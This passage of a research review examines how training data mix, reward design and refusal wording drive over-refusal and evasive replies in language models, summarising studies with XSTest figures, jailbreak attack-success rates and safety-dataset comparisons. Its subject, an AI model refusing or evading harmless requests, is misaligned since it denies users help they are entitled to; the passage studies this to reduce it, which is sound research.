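Several recent methods reduce over-refusal by means other than changing the proportions of prompts. *AlphaAlign* (2025) penalizes over-refusals in the reward and reports gains in both safety and helpfulness. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, two components designed to protect usefulness cut over-refusal on XSTest from 14.4% to 1.2%. Developers still include harmless prompts, however. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward a model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning before giving a safe answer, and they include harmless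 prompts to keep the model from collapsing into refusals.

Their early attempts also showed that training on one kind of prompt can affect behaviour on the other. Rewarding harmful reasoning on harmful prompts made the reasoning on ordinary prompts more harmful and the answers to them less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately fixed this.

Model size seems to matter here, as it did for preference models. In early versions of Beam, Reflection enlarged the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or the recipe. Over-refusal fell by a relative 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests dropped by 3.1%. The small loss of safety suggests that the larger model was somewhat more willing to answer, but the much larger fall in over-refusal suggests that it was also better at distinguishing harmful requests from ordinary ones.

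## Does evasiveness come from the prompts or from how the answers are judged?

A larger share of harmful prompts in reinforcement learning makes a model refuse more often, but it doesn't determine how the model refuses. A model can refuse to help with a burglary by saying "I can't answer that" or by explaining what burglary does to people. In the constitutional AI paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic write that their earlier assistant gave evasive replies like the first ultimately because crowdworkers had rewarded such replies to harmful requests. After one objectionable request, the assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

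### What the crowdworkers' choices could teach

The red-team workers picked the more harmful of two replies. This also identified the less harmful one, but someone judging only harm has no reason to rank a thoughtful refusal above a stock one. "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, while a long explanation gives the worker more to object to. Bai, Jones and colleagues point out that once a bare refusal counts as the least harmful reply, it is hard to improve on, so more labels of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

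Each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so later turns tended to start from an assistant that had already misbehaved. Bai, Jones and colleagues say that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like. The data would seldom have shown an assistant declining well, meeting an objection and declining well again, which may be why evasiveness persisted once it started. In the later audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, only about 12% of the preferred answers they labelled were good refusals, which supports the general point that such examples were rare.

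Anthropic wanted a "hostage negotiator" that would talk users out of harmful plans, and it would need to keep trying when they pushed back. To learn this, a model needs comparisons that favor a persuasive refusal over a blunt one.

Bai, Jones and colleagues planned to collect such comparisons by asking workers to choose the best possible reply. But in early versions of the task, some workers had found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply, and made errors. A feedback model avoids that conflict because it doesn't have to provoke the answers it judges.

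### Same prompts, different judges

Because every reinforcement-learning run in the constitutional paper used the same pool of prompts, its human-feedback and constitutional models offer a comparison with that mix held fixed. Several other things differed:

| | Human-feedback model | Constitutional model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning prompts | Shared pool | Shared pool |
| Judge of harmlessness | Crowdworkers looking for the more harmful reply | A feedback model applying principles |
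| Source of the red-team answers compared | Mostly an early, weaker assistant | The constitutional model after supervised fine-tuning |
| Red-team share of the preference model's comparisons | Roughly a quarter | 57% |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | A pretrained model | The constitutional model after supervised fine-tuning |

The "roughly a quarter" is an estimate from the counts of human-written data, because the paper doesn't give the mix for that preference model.

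The researchers found that the constitutional model was "virtually never evasive". When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the human-feedback model said it could not respond to this content, while the constitutional model described racial bias in arrests, charges, sentencing and legal defence. In the published samples, the human-feedback model gave full answers to people describing depression or an abusive partner, but not to questions about Muslims or Asians. This pattern could come from either the prompts or how the answers were judged, since hostile questions about such groups were common in the red-team data.

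The evidence that the human-feedback model became *more* evasive during training is less direct. Its harmlessness Elo score fell in the later stages. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspect that growing evasiveness lowered the score, because they had told the crowdworkers comparing the models to prefer a thoughtful reply over an evasive one when both were equally harmless.

Another measurement supports the researchers' suspicion. They trained a model to predict people's ratings of how harmful a conversation is, from 0 to 4, and used it to score 256 replies to each of 64 red-team prompts. By this measure, the human-feedback model's replies became steadily less harmful. If judges still liked them less, they probably disliked the manner of the replies. But the researchers warn that the scale may be poorly calibrated, and they report no count of evasive replies.

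The proportions of comparisons also suggest that the prompt mix is not the main cause of evasiveness. Red-team comparisons made up more than twice as large a share of the preference model's data for the constitutional model as for the other model, yet the constitutional model was far less evasive.

The new instructions to judges confound the Elo scores and probably shifted them in the constitutional model's favour. They cannot have caused the difference in the replies themselves, because they applied only to tests of finished models, and the human labels used in training came from before the instructions changed.

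The different starting points are a more serious problem. Before reinforcement learning, the constitutional model had learned to imitate revised replies that the researchers found were rarely evasive, so it may have had no evasive habit for the preference model to remove. This still doesn't support the explanation based on proportions, since 73% of the answers in that supervised stage were replies to red-team prompts. But good example answers could partly explain a result that would otherwise be attributed to the AI labels.

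The answers being compared matter too, because a judge can reward a thoughtful refusal only if one of the two answers contains it. The constitutional model probably supplied such answers much more often than the early assistant that talked to the crowdworkers. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the answers and their labels matter more than the mix of prompts, but it can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of better answers.

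### What the constitutional run changed instead of the mix

None of the 16 principles used for comparisons mentions evasiveness, but three warn against overreaction. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues added such wording after seeing harsh replies, and thought it improved the model's behaviour.

Other principles may have discouraged stock replies without being written for that purpose. One favours the answer that responds "in the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial manner". A bare refusal and a careful explanation might be judged equally harmless, but the explanation should be judged more thoughtful. With 16 principles used across the labels, the preference model's training therefore somewhat favours explained refusals, even if most of the principles are about harm. The researchers also found that using many principles made the preference model more robust than using one for every label.

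The researchers also adjusted the strength of the labels. Clamping the labels from written-out reasoning so that they stayed within 20–80% helped slightly, and a range of 40–60%, which the researchers adopted, helped more.

Under the preference-model formula, the favoured answer needs a lead of about 4.6 points to match a 99% label, 1.4 points to match an 80% label, and only 0.4 points to match a 60% label. A model trained against the clamped scores therefore gains much less from making a condemnation more emphatic.

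Clamping may also have acted partly like a change in the proportions of red-team and ordinary prompts. It weakened only the harmlessness labels and left the human helpfulness labels as plain wins and losses, which would tend to shrink the score differences on red-team prompts relative to those on ordinary ones. The researchers didn't test this. But clamping can't be essential for avoiding evasiveness, because the version without written reasoning didn't use it, and they describe their constitutional models in general as almost never evasive.

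The researchers judged the reworded principles by reading replies and did not measure how much any of these changes reduced evasiveness. With too much reinforcement learning, constitutional models trained with these changes became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-team prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such model firmly rejected the idea, then called the user "valued and worthy exactly as you are".

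Both systems drew on a shared pool of prompts, and both therefore ended up with stock phrases when they were trained too hard. How the answers were judged seems to have affected which phrases they used. Declining to engage was a safe way to score well with crowdworkers who were looking for harm, but condemnation and reassurance scored well once the constitution replaced the crowdworkers' labels.

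### Stock refusals and reasons as training examples

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the stock refusal statement from the rationale, meaning the reasons for refusing. They took 256 harmful requests from an existing safety dataset and used a language model to rewrite the answers in different forms. One form had only the statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Another had only the rationale, and a third had the statement followed by the rationale.

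They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each form, always with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions. They then repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 harmful requests, which raised the harmful share of the training examples from 20% to as much as 67%. This allows the effects of the answers and the mix to be compared.

The table gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model refused, calculated from the reported compliance rates. In each cell, the first figure is for 256 harmful examples and the second for 2,048.

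| Base model | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% → 84% | 61% → 65% | 29% → 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% → 59% | 51% → 57% | 25% → 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% → 60% | 56% → 58% | 32% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% → 80% | 63% → 66% | 35% → 46% |

In these tests, the form of the answer usually mattered more than the mix, but the two interacted. Averaged over the four models, removing the opening statement from a full refusal, leaving only the rationale, cut false refusals by about 28 points with the smallest safety set and 25 points with the largest. Using eight times as many harmful examples raised false refusals by 17 points when the answers were bare statements, 7 points when they were rationales and 4 points when they were full refusals. The number of harmful examples had a large effect on the Llama model trained on bare statements but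 hardly any on the one trained on rationales.

The rationale-only models remained fairly safe. With 256 harmful examples, they complied with 0–4% of requests in one harmful test set and 3–6% in a second, where the other models complied with 0–3%. With 512 examples, two of them complied with 11% and 12% of requests in the second set, so the gain may come with a small loss of safety. On jailbreak tests, the rationale-only models did about as well as models trained on full refusals.

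Kim and Kim also tested why the opening refusal statement raises false refusals so much. False refusals stayed low when they shortened the rationales to one sentence, about the length of a refusal statement, so length is not the main reason. Moving the refusal statement from the beginning to the end of the answer cut the Llama model's false refusals from 61% to 40%. Fixed wording apparently raises false refusals more at the start of an answer than later on.

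An opening can increase false refusals even if it isn't itself a refusal. When the researchers started every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", the Llama model's false refusals rose from 29% to 56%, and the other three models' rates rose too. Only the answers to harmful requests had this opening, so the models could learn to link it with anything that sounded risky. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one model trained this way thanked them for asking, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber, while the rationale-only model explained how to use epoxy putty.

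A keyword test supports this explanation. The researchers added a refusal statement only to training answers whose requests contained the word "shoot". The Llama model's compliance with harmless questions containing that word, such as how to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance barely changed for questions about drugs, killing or stealing, but it also fell for questions about money.

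The figures probably overstate the difference somewhat. The automatic judge counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any apology or disclaimer, even if the model then gave the information. Models trained to open with "I'm sorry" are therefore more likely to have useful answers counted as refusals. The judge's decisions agreed well with human judgments, but the researchers checked this only on answers from the rationale-only Llama model.

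The experiment also measures over-refusal rather than evasiveness, and its models copied the answers instead of learning from judgments of them. But it links the two problems by showing that teaching a model stock replies to harmful requests, which is evasive but not over-refusal, can make it refuse harmless requests too.

### Rewarding a useful refusal

OpenAI has tested a change of judging standard in reinforcement learning. In its older approach, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a replacement that scores each answer's safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

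$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by clearly explaining a refusal and offering constructive alternatives. Suppose a stock refusal to a dangerous request scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while an explained refusal with a useful alternative scores 1 and 0.6. The rewards are then 0.1 and 0.6. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. The explained refusal gets the highest reward and is close to the "hostage negotiator" response. A model can no longer get a high reward on harmful requests just by recognizing them.

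Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches using two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and mix of other post-training data. They tested both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. On malicious prompts, the new model's safe answers were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale, while safety was similar. When the user's intent was unclear, the new model was also safer.

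Part of the helpfulness gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. Ratings from people who did not use that scale are better evidence. Three to five reviewers compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old model's.

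This OpenAI result is the closest parallel to the labelling explanation in a modern system, because the answers improved without any deliberate change in the proportions of prompts. But it doesn't show that the change in reward alone caused the improvement, because OpenAI also changed the supervised examples to teach the model to choose between a full answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal with alternatives. The researchers also measured helpfulness rather than counting evasive replies.

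Other researchers have begun to treat the wording of a refusal separately from the decision to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method adjusts a model while it is running, and is meant to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### How much each one explains

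No study here varied both the judge and the prompt mix in reinforcement learning, so how much each contributes to evasiveness is unknown. The answers and labels better explain why Anthropic's early assistants gave stock replies. The constitutional model trained on the same reinforcement-learning prompts and a higher share of red-team comparisons, yet it almost never gave such replies, so the prompt mix is unlikely to be the main cause.

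The mix still affects how strongly a model learns whatever its labels reward. Bai, Jones and colleagues report that by changing the balance between optimizing for helpfulness and for harmlessness, they could produce models that were extremely avoidant or that almost always engaged with sensitive subjects. They give no measurements, but this agrees with their partial success in using more helpfulness prompts. Both observations come from models trained on labels that already rewarded evasion, so less training on red-team prompts would naturally make the models less evasive.

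Changing the mix of harmful and ordinary prompts can make stock replies less common, but it can't teach a model a better way to refuse if the judges never reward one. In OpenAI's earlier experiment, adding soft-refusal prompts improved the model's style, but the written rules already described what a good soft refusal should contain.

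## How much does a larger share of harmful prompts increase over-refusal?

The most direct measurements come from experiments with supervised fine-tuning, not constitutional feedback. In these experiments, the training response to a harmful prompt is usually a refusal, so a larger share of harmful prompts also means that the model trains on more refusals.

The results bear most directly on the supervised stage of the 2022 constitutional run, where 73% of the answers were replies to red-team prompts. Refusals probably spread to similar-looking harmless prompts in later stages too, since preference models trained only on harmlessness data also favoured refusing most of XSTest's safe prompts. C3AI, which trained models on written principles, also scored them for exaggerated safety.

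The size of the effect in one training setup doesn't carry over to another. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues found that the share of harmful prompts barely affected over-refusal in fine-tuning but affected it a lot in reinforcement learning with the same prompts. Even within fine-tuning, Kim and Kim found a much larger effect when the answers were stock refusals than when they were explanations.

### How XSTest measures over-refusal

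XSTest has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with a dangerous second meaning, as in executing a plan, or a figure of speech, as in killing time. Others set violence in a video game or ask for the definition of a crime. Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. These pairs help show whether a model can tell the two kinds apart or simply refuses more.

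Two people labelled each response by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, and they agreed on 94% to 98% of prompts, depending on the model. An answer that only offers an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, counts as a full refusal. The researchers also tried two automated methods, a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and classification by GPT-4. The table gives the share of safe prompts that each model refused fully or partly.

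| Model | Labelled by hand | Phrase search | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8% | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |

All three methods rank the models in the same order, but the rates differ a lot. The phrase search mistakenly counted a reply that began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. Fine-tuning studies use different judges, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

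The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on which prompts are tested. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in safe contexts such as video games, but only 3 of the 25 about public figures and institutions. Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, 13 were about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Without that type of prompt, GPT-4 would have had only 3 full refusals.

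Röttger and colleagues suspect that models learn crude rules, such as refusing whenever "killing" appears, because such words occurred mostly in harmful prompts during safety training. They couldn't check this for Llama 2 because Meta hasn't published the details of its training data.

### Adding harmful examples to a fixed set of ordinary ones

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones with safe answers. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 500 to 1,000 harmful examples were enough to reduce harmful answers substantially. With 2,000, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, though harmful examples made up only 9% of the mix. Its scores on general benchmarks barely changed, so those benchmarks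 would not have revealed the problem.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the same safety data to test which examples help most. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 1,000 safety examples. Some sets of safety examples were random, while others contained only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across categories of harm. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils.

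| Safety examples added | Share of the mix | Attack success, random examples | Attack success, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 58% | about 58% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Going from 500 examples to 1,000 lowered attack success by less than two points, while over-refusal on XSTest kept rising as the researchers added examples. They show this rise in graphs but don't give the rates.

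Pham and colleagues also found that some examples in the safety data refuse harmless requests. One instruction is to research the laws about store robberies in Kentucky, and the answer begins "No, robbery is illegal". Training on such answers directly teaches a model to over-refuse, which could explain part of the result in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. It can't explain all of it, because over-refusal also rose with the sets that Pham and colleagues had restricted to refusals of harmful requests.

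### Varying the share of general data

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, from Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, came closer to isolating the effect of the share in October 2026. The team first ran into the problem by accident. To make the model safer, they raised the number of harmful starting prompts, called seeds, from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusals, with several for many of the seeds. They kept the general data at 200 examples, so its share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

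They then corrected the mix in two steps. The small tests for these versions had 16 harmful requests and 34 harmless ones.

| Version | Refusals | Helpful examples | General examples | General share | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 50.2% | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
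| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The shares here follow from the counts. The developers print 48.7% for v3, which doesn't match theirs.

Only the general data changed between v2 and v3, and wrongful refusals fell from 17 to 8. Fewer harmful examples can't explain the drop, because the number of refusals in training stayed the same. Between v3 and v4, the general share hardly moved, but the developers added helpful answers to harmless requests, including some from people asking how to help a friend in crisis. Wrongful refusals halved again, an early sign that the choice of harmless prompts to balance the harmful ones matters.

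The developers then ran a more controlled scan, in which they kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples the same and trained six models with general data making up 10% to 60% of the mix. The table's general example counts and refusal shares are calculated from those figures, and the over-refusal in the 30% row comes from a combined score that the developers report.

| General share | General examples | Refusals as a share of the mix | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
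|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 200 | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 30% | about 780 | 59% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 |
| 40% | about 1,210 | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | about 1,820 | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | about 2,730 | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

At a general share of 20%, the model refused all 16 harmful requests, and its over-refusal rate was between those at 10% and 30%. Safety weakened from 40% onwards, while over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% before rising to 11.8% at 60%. The developers recommend a general share of about 40% but describe the result as exploratory.

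The fall from 11 wrongful refusals to 2 is too large to attribute easily to the choice of test prompts. The rise at 60% is much weaker evidence because it consists of two extra refusals. The developers point out that the rise appeared in both groups of harmless prompts, but that means one extra refusal in each. The 60% mix is no worse than the 50% mix on their combined score, the harmonic mean of safety and the rate of answering harmless requests (90.9 against 90.7).

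Version v4 gives a rough idea of the noise. Its data is almost the same as the 50% mix in the scan, with 1,700 general examples instead of about 1,820, yet it wrongly refused 4 requests instead of 2. That difference is as large as the one between the 50% and 60% mixes. The slight loss of safety from 40% onwards is just as uncertain, because it amounts to one or two requests. Each mix also had only one training run.

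When the developers later tested v4 on more prompts, it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 14.3%). They didn't repeat the scan with these larger tests, so the best general share remains uncertain even for this small model.

### Is it the number of harmful examples or their proportion?

With $H$ harmful examples and $G$ harmless ones, the harmful share is

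$$s = \frac{H}{H+G}$$

Any experiment that changes the share must change at least one of the two counts. Bianchi and colleagues raised $H$ with $G$ fixed, as did Pham and colleagues, so their results can't show whether over-refusal rose because the models saw more refusals or because refusals made up a larger part of the training.

The Manacá scan raised $G$ with $H$ fixed, so a change in the number of harmful examples can't explain the improvement. But the total grew from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500, so some of the improvement could come from training on more ordinary answers. That training might have helped even if the developers had added refusals at the same rate.

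A developer could separate these explanations by multiplying both kinds of data by the same factor. The Manacá versions allow a rough comparison of this kind. In the version before v2, 200 general examples made up about 49% of the data, so it had roughly 400 examples in all. Version v3 had about 3,400, with a similar share of general examples. If over-refusal "nearly doubled" to 50% in v2, it must have been a little above 25% in the earlier version, and it was 23.5% in v3. Over-refusal was therefore about the same in these two versions, even though v3 had about eight times as much data.

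This comparison relies on an inferred rate, and the earlier version may have differed in other ways. But it agrees with the change from v2 to v3, when over-refusal halved while the number of refusals stayed the same. In this project, the balance seems to have mattered more than the number of harmful examples.

The overall proportion of harmful examples is a poor predictor of over-refusal across projects. The LLaMA model gave overcautious answers to more than half of its safe test prompts when 9% of its training examples were harmful. The Manacá model wrongly refused about 12% when refusals made up 34% of its data. The number of harmful examples was fairly similar (2,000 and 1,539), but the models, languages and tests differed.

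The harmless data differed too. The Manacá mix included helpful answers to some sensitive requests, while the LLaMA model's 20,000 instructions were general-purpose. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training data had too few examples resembling XSTest's prompts.

### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataRx* that even the number and the proportion together don't determine the result. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including maths, coding and translation. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so they added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks.

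| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, random examples | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, DataRx selection | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, random examples | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx selection | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets. At the same ratio, random examples from Aegis made all three models safer, while random examples from BeaverTails made them less safe, probably because some BeaverTails answers don't refuse. In one example, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food. The model's own answer was a refusal, but training on the dataset's answer teaches it to discuss getting a friend to eat one.

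DataRx selects the examples that have the most to teach a particular model. For each harmful request, it compares the dataset's answer with the one the model already gives:

$$\text{score} = R(\text{dataset's answer}) - R(\text{model's own answer})$$

Here $R$ measures how much closer an answer's internal representation is to 100 known refusals than to 100 known harmful answers, averaged over the model's layers. A high score means the dataset's answer is a much clearer refusal than the model's own.

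Zhang and colleagues considered only refusals of harmful requests, and this filter probably accounts for much of the improvement on BeaverTails. Pham and colleagues' balanced selection uses a similar filter and lowered Llama 3's attack success rate from 59.2% to 27.9%. DataRx's scoring lowered it further, to 13.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the ratio while training on maths problems. As they added more BeaverTails data, safety got worse. A small amount of Aegis data greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. They suggest the models may have overfitted to the limited range of risks in the selected examples.

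Safer models in these tests generally refused more of XSTest's safe prompts. The results are in graphs, which show the direction of this trade-off more clearly than its size. But they also show that a larger share of harmful prompts can make a model less cautious if the answers to those prompts are partly compliant.

### Over-refusal in current frontier models

At least some frontier models now have low over-refusal rates on broad sets of benign requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that its rate is among the lowest of any recent model and that it still performs well on harmful requests. The trade-off can still appear in particular areas. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

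For older models, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives refusal rates on benign requests of 0.13% for Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5. Such refusals occurred mainly on subjects like chemical weapons and cybersecurity. These rates aren't comparable with XSTest scores, because the prompts are different.

Nobody outside the company can link these rates to a particular prompt mix. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Even if the mix were known, a refusal rate would be hard to interpret because some of the blocking happens outside the model.

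Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send queries about some topics to another model, Opus 4.8. At launch, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes justified triggers, so it isn't an over-refusal rate. Anthropic had reduced false alarms by the release of Fable 5.1, but its classifiers still blocked some benign uses. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

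Developers can change these safeguards without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company revised the constitution that defines what its biology classifier should allow, then retrained the classifier on new data. The new version triggers on many fewer harmless biology requests. Users could therefore see fewer wrongful blocks even if the mix of prompts used to train the main model stayed the same.

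## Does it matter which harmless prompts balance the harmful ones?

The change from v3 to v4 of the Manacá model suggested that over-refusal depends on which harmless prompts a developer adds, as well as on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts.

### Why easy prompts leave the boundary untaught

Suppose the training data pairs harmful requests with refusals, and requests about recipes and spreadsheets with helpful answers. A model can fit this data equally well with the rule "refuse anything harmful" or the rule "refuse anything that sounds dangerous". The two rules give different results only on borderline prompts, which this data doesn't include. Adding more recipe requests wouldn't help the model learn the first rule instead of the second.

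With $H$ harmful prompts, $G$ ordinary ones and $B$ borderline ones, there are two shares to keep track of:

$$s_{\text{overall}} = \frac{H}{H+G+B} \qquad s_{\text{local}} = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The refusal threshold on borderline prompts depends on the local share of harmful prompts (their share of harmful and borderline prompts combined) rather than their overall share. In a mix of 1,000 harmful prompts and 20,000 ordinary ones, swapping 1,000 of the ordinary prompts for borderline ones leaves the overall share at 4.8% but cuts the local share from 100% to 50%.

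Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, to refuse harmful requests to locate something in a picture, such as a spot where someone could use drugs unnoticed. Their training mix had 120 refusals, 1,400 harmless requests on related subjects and 1,548 everyday object-finding tasks. One variant left out the 1,400 related requests. The shares in the table come from these counts.

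| | Full mix | Without the related harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals as a share of all examples | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| Refusals as a share of safety-related examples | 7.9% | 100% |
| Refuses harmless requests on harm-related subjects (VLSU) | 3.7% | 68.0% |
| Refuses answerable questions about people (BBQ-V) | 1.3% | 100% |
| Refuses harmless requests that look risky (MOSSBench) | 24.7% | 91.3% |
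| Succeeds at ordinary pointing tasks | 65.4% | 65.1% |

Everyday tasks still made up 93% of the data in the second variant, and the model did them about as well as before. But training on these tasks barely reduced how often it refused harmless requests that touched on a sensitive subject.

The harmless examples also had to call for the same form of answer as the test prompts. In another variant, Shayegani and colleagues removed every safety example with a written answer and kept those in which the model marks a location. Over-refusal stayed at 4.3% on VLSU's location requests but rose to 55% on MOSSBench, where the model has to answer in writing.

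### Harmless wording that becomes a cue for refusal

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless text. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training a model to refuse the request also links refusal with making a video, endorsing a product and the words "Can you help me". The researchers call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

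To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up prompts. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included harmless data, it refused 71%. That fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the prompts to be much less like the originals.

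They then paired the cleaned-up prompts with helpful answers and used the pairs as the harmless half of the training data. The table compares these 248 matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The reinforcement learning runs used a rule-based reward.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning, Alpaca | Fine-tuning, matched | Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | Reinforcement learning, matched |
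|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Refuses school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses harmless counterparts of harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| Refuses hard borderline prompts (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Attack success rate (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

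The fine-tuning comparison probably makes generic data look worse than it is. A model that has just trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions shouldn't refuse 96% of school maths problems, which look nothing like attacks. The training objective weights the harmful and harmless parts separately, so the refusal examples may have had much more influence than their share of the data. The paper's text also says that over-refusal fell after training on matched data, but in these fine-tuning runs it rose on every test in the table.

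The reinforcement learning results are easier to believe. With Alpaca, the model answered everyday requests and maths problems almost normally but refused nearly every hard borderline prompt. This is what we would expect if ordinary prompts protect ordinary behaviour but don't teach the model where the boundary is. The matched data greatly reduced these refusals, but attacks succeeded three times as often.

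Xue and colleagues also ran a test that varied mainly how closely the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. They rewrote the matched prompts to be less and less similar, then fine-tuned on each version. Refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% after a slight rewrite and to 60% after a looser one. Fine-tuning on the loosely related prompts worked about as badly as using all of Alpaca. These rates come from a keyword search, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact values.

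### Harmless prompts written like attacks

Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in a role-play or a hypothetical, and a model can learn to refuse the role-play or hypothetical itself. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) took its training data from the model's own failures. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and had three automated judges vote on whether each answer was harmful. They kept the prompts that sometimes drew a harmful answer, about 2,400 per model, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers.

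They trained on half of these prompts, either the half that worked most often or a random half. In further runs, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The ranges below cover both ways of choosing the harmful half and, for attack-styled prompts, two test sets.

| Model and training data | Attack success rate | Refuses attack-styled harmless prompts | Refuses plain harmless prompts |
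|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Harmful only | 2.1–3.1% | 74–84% | 32–36% |
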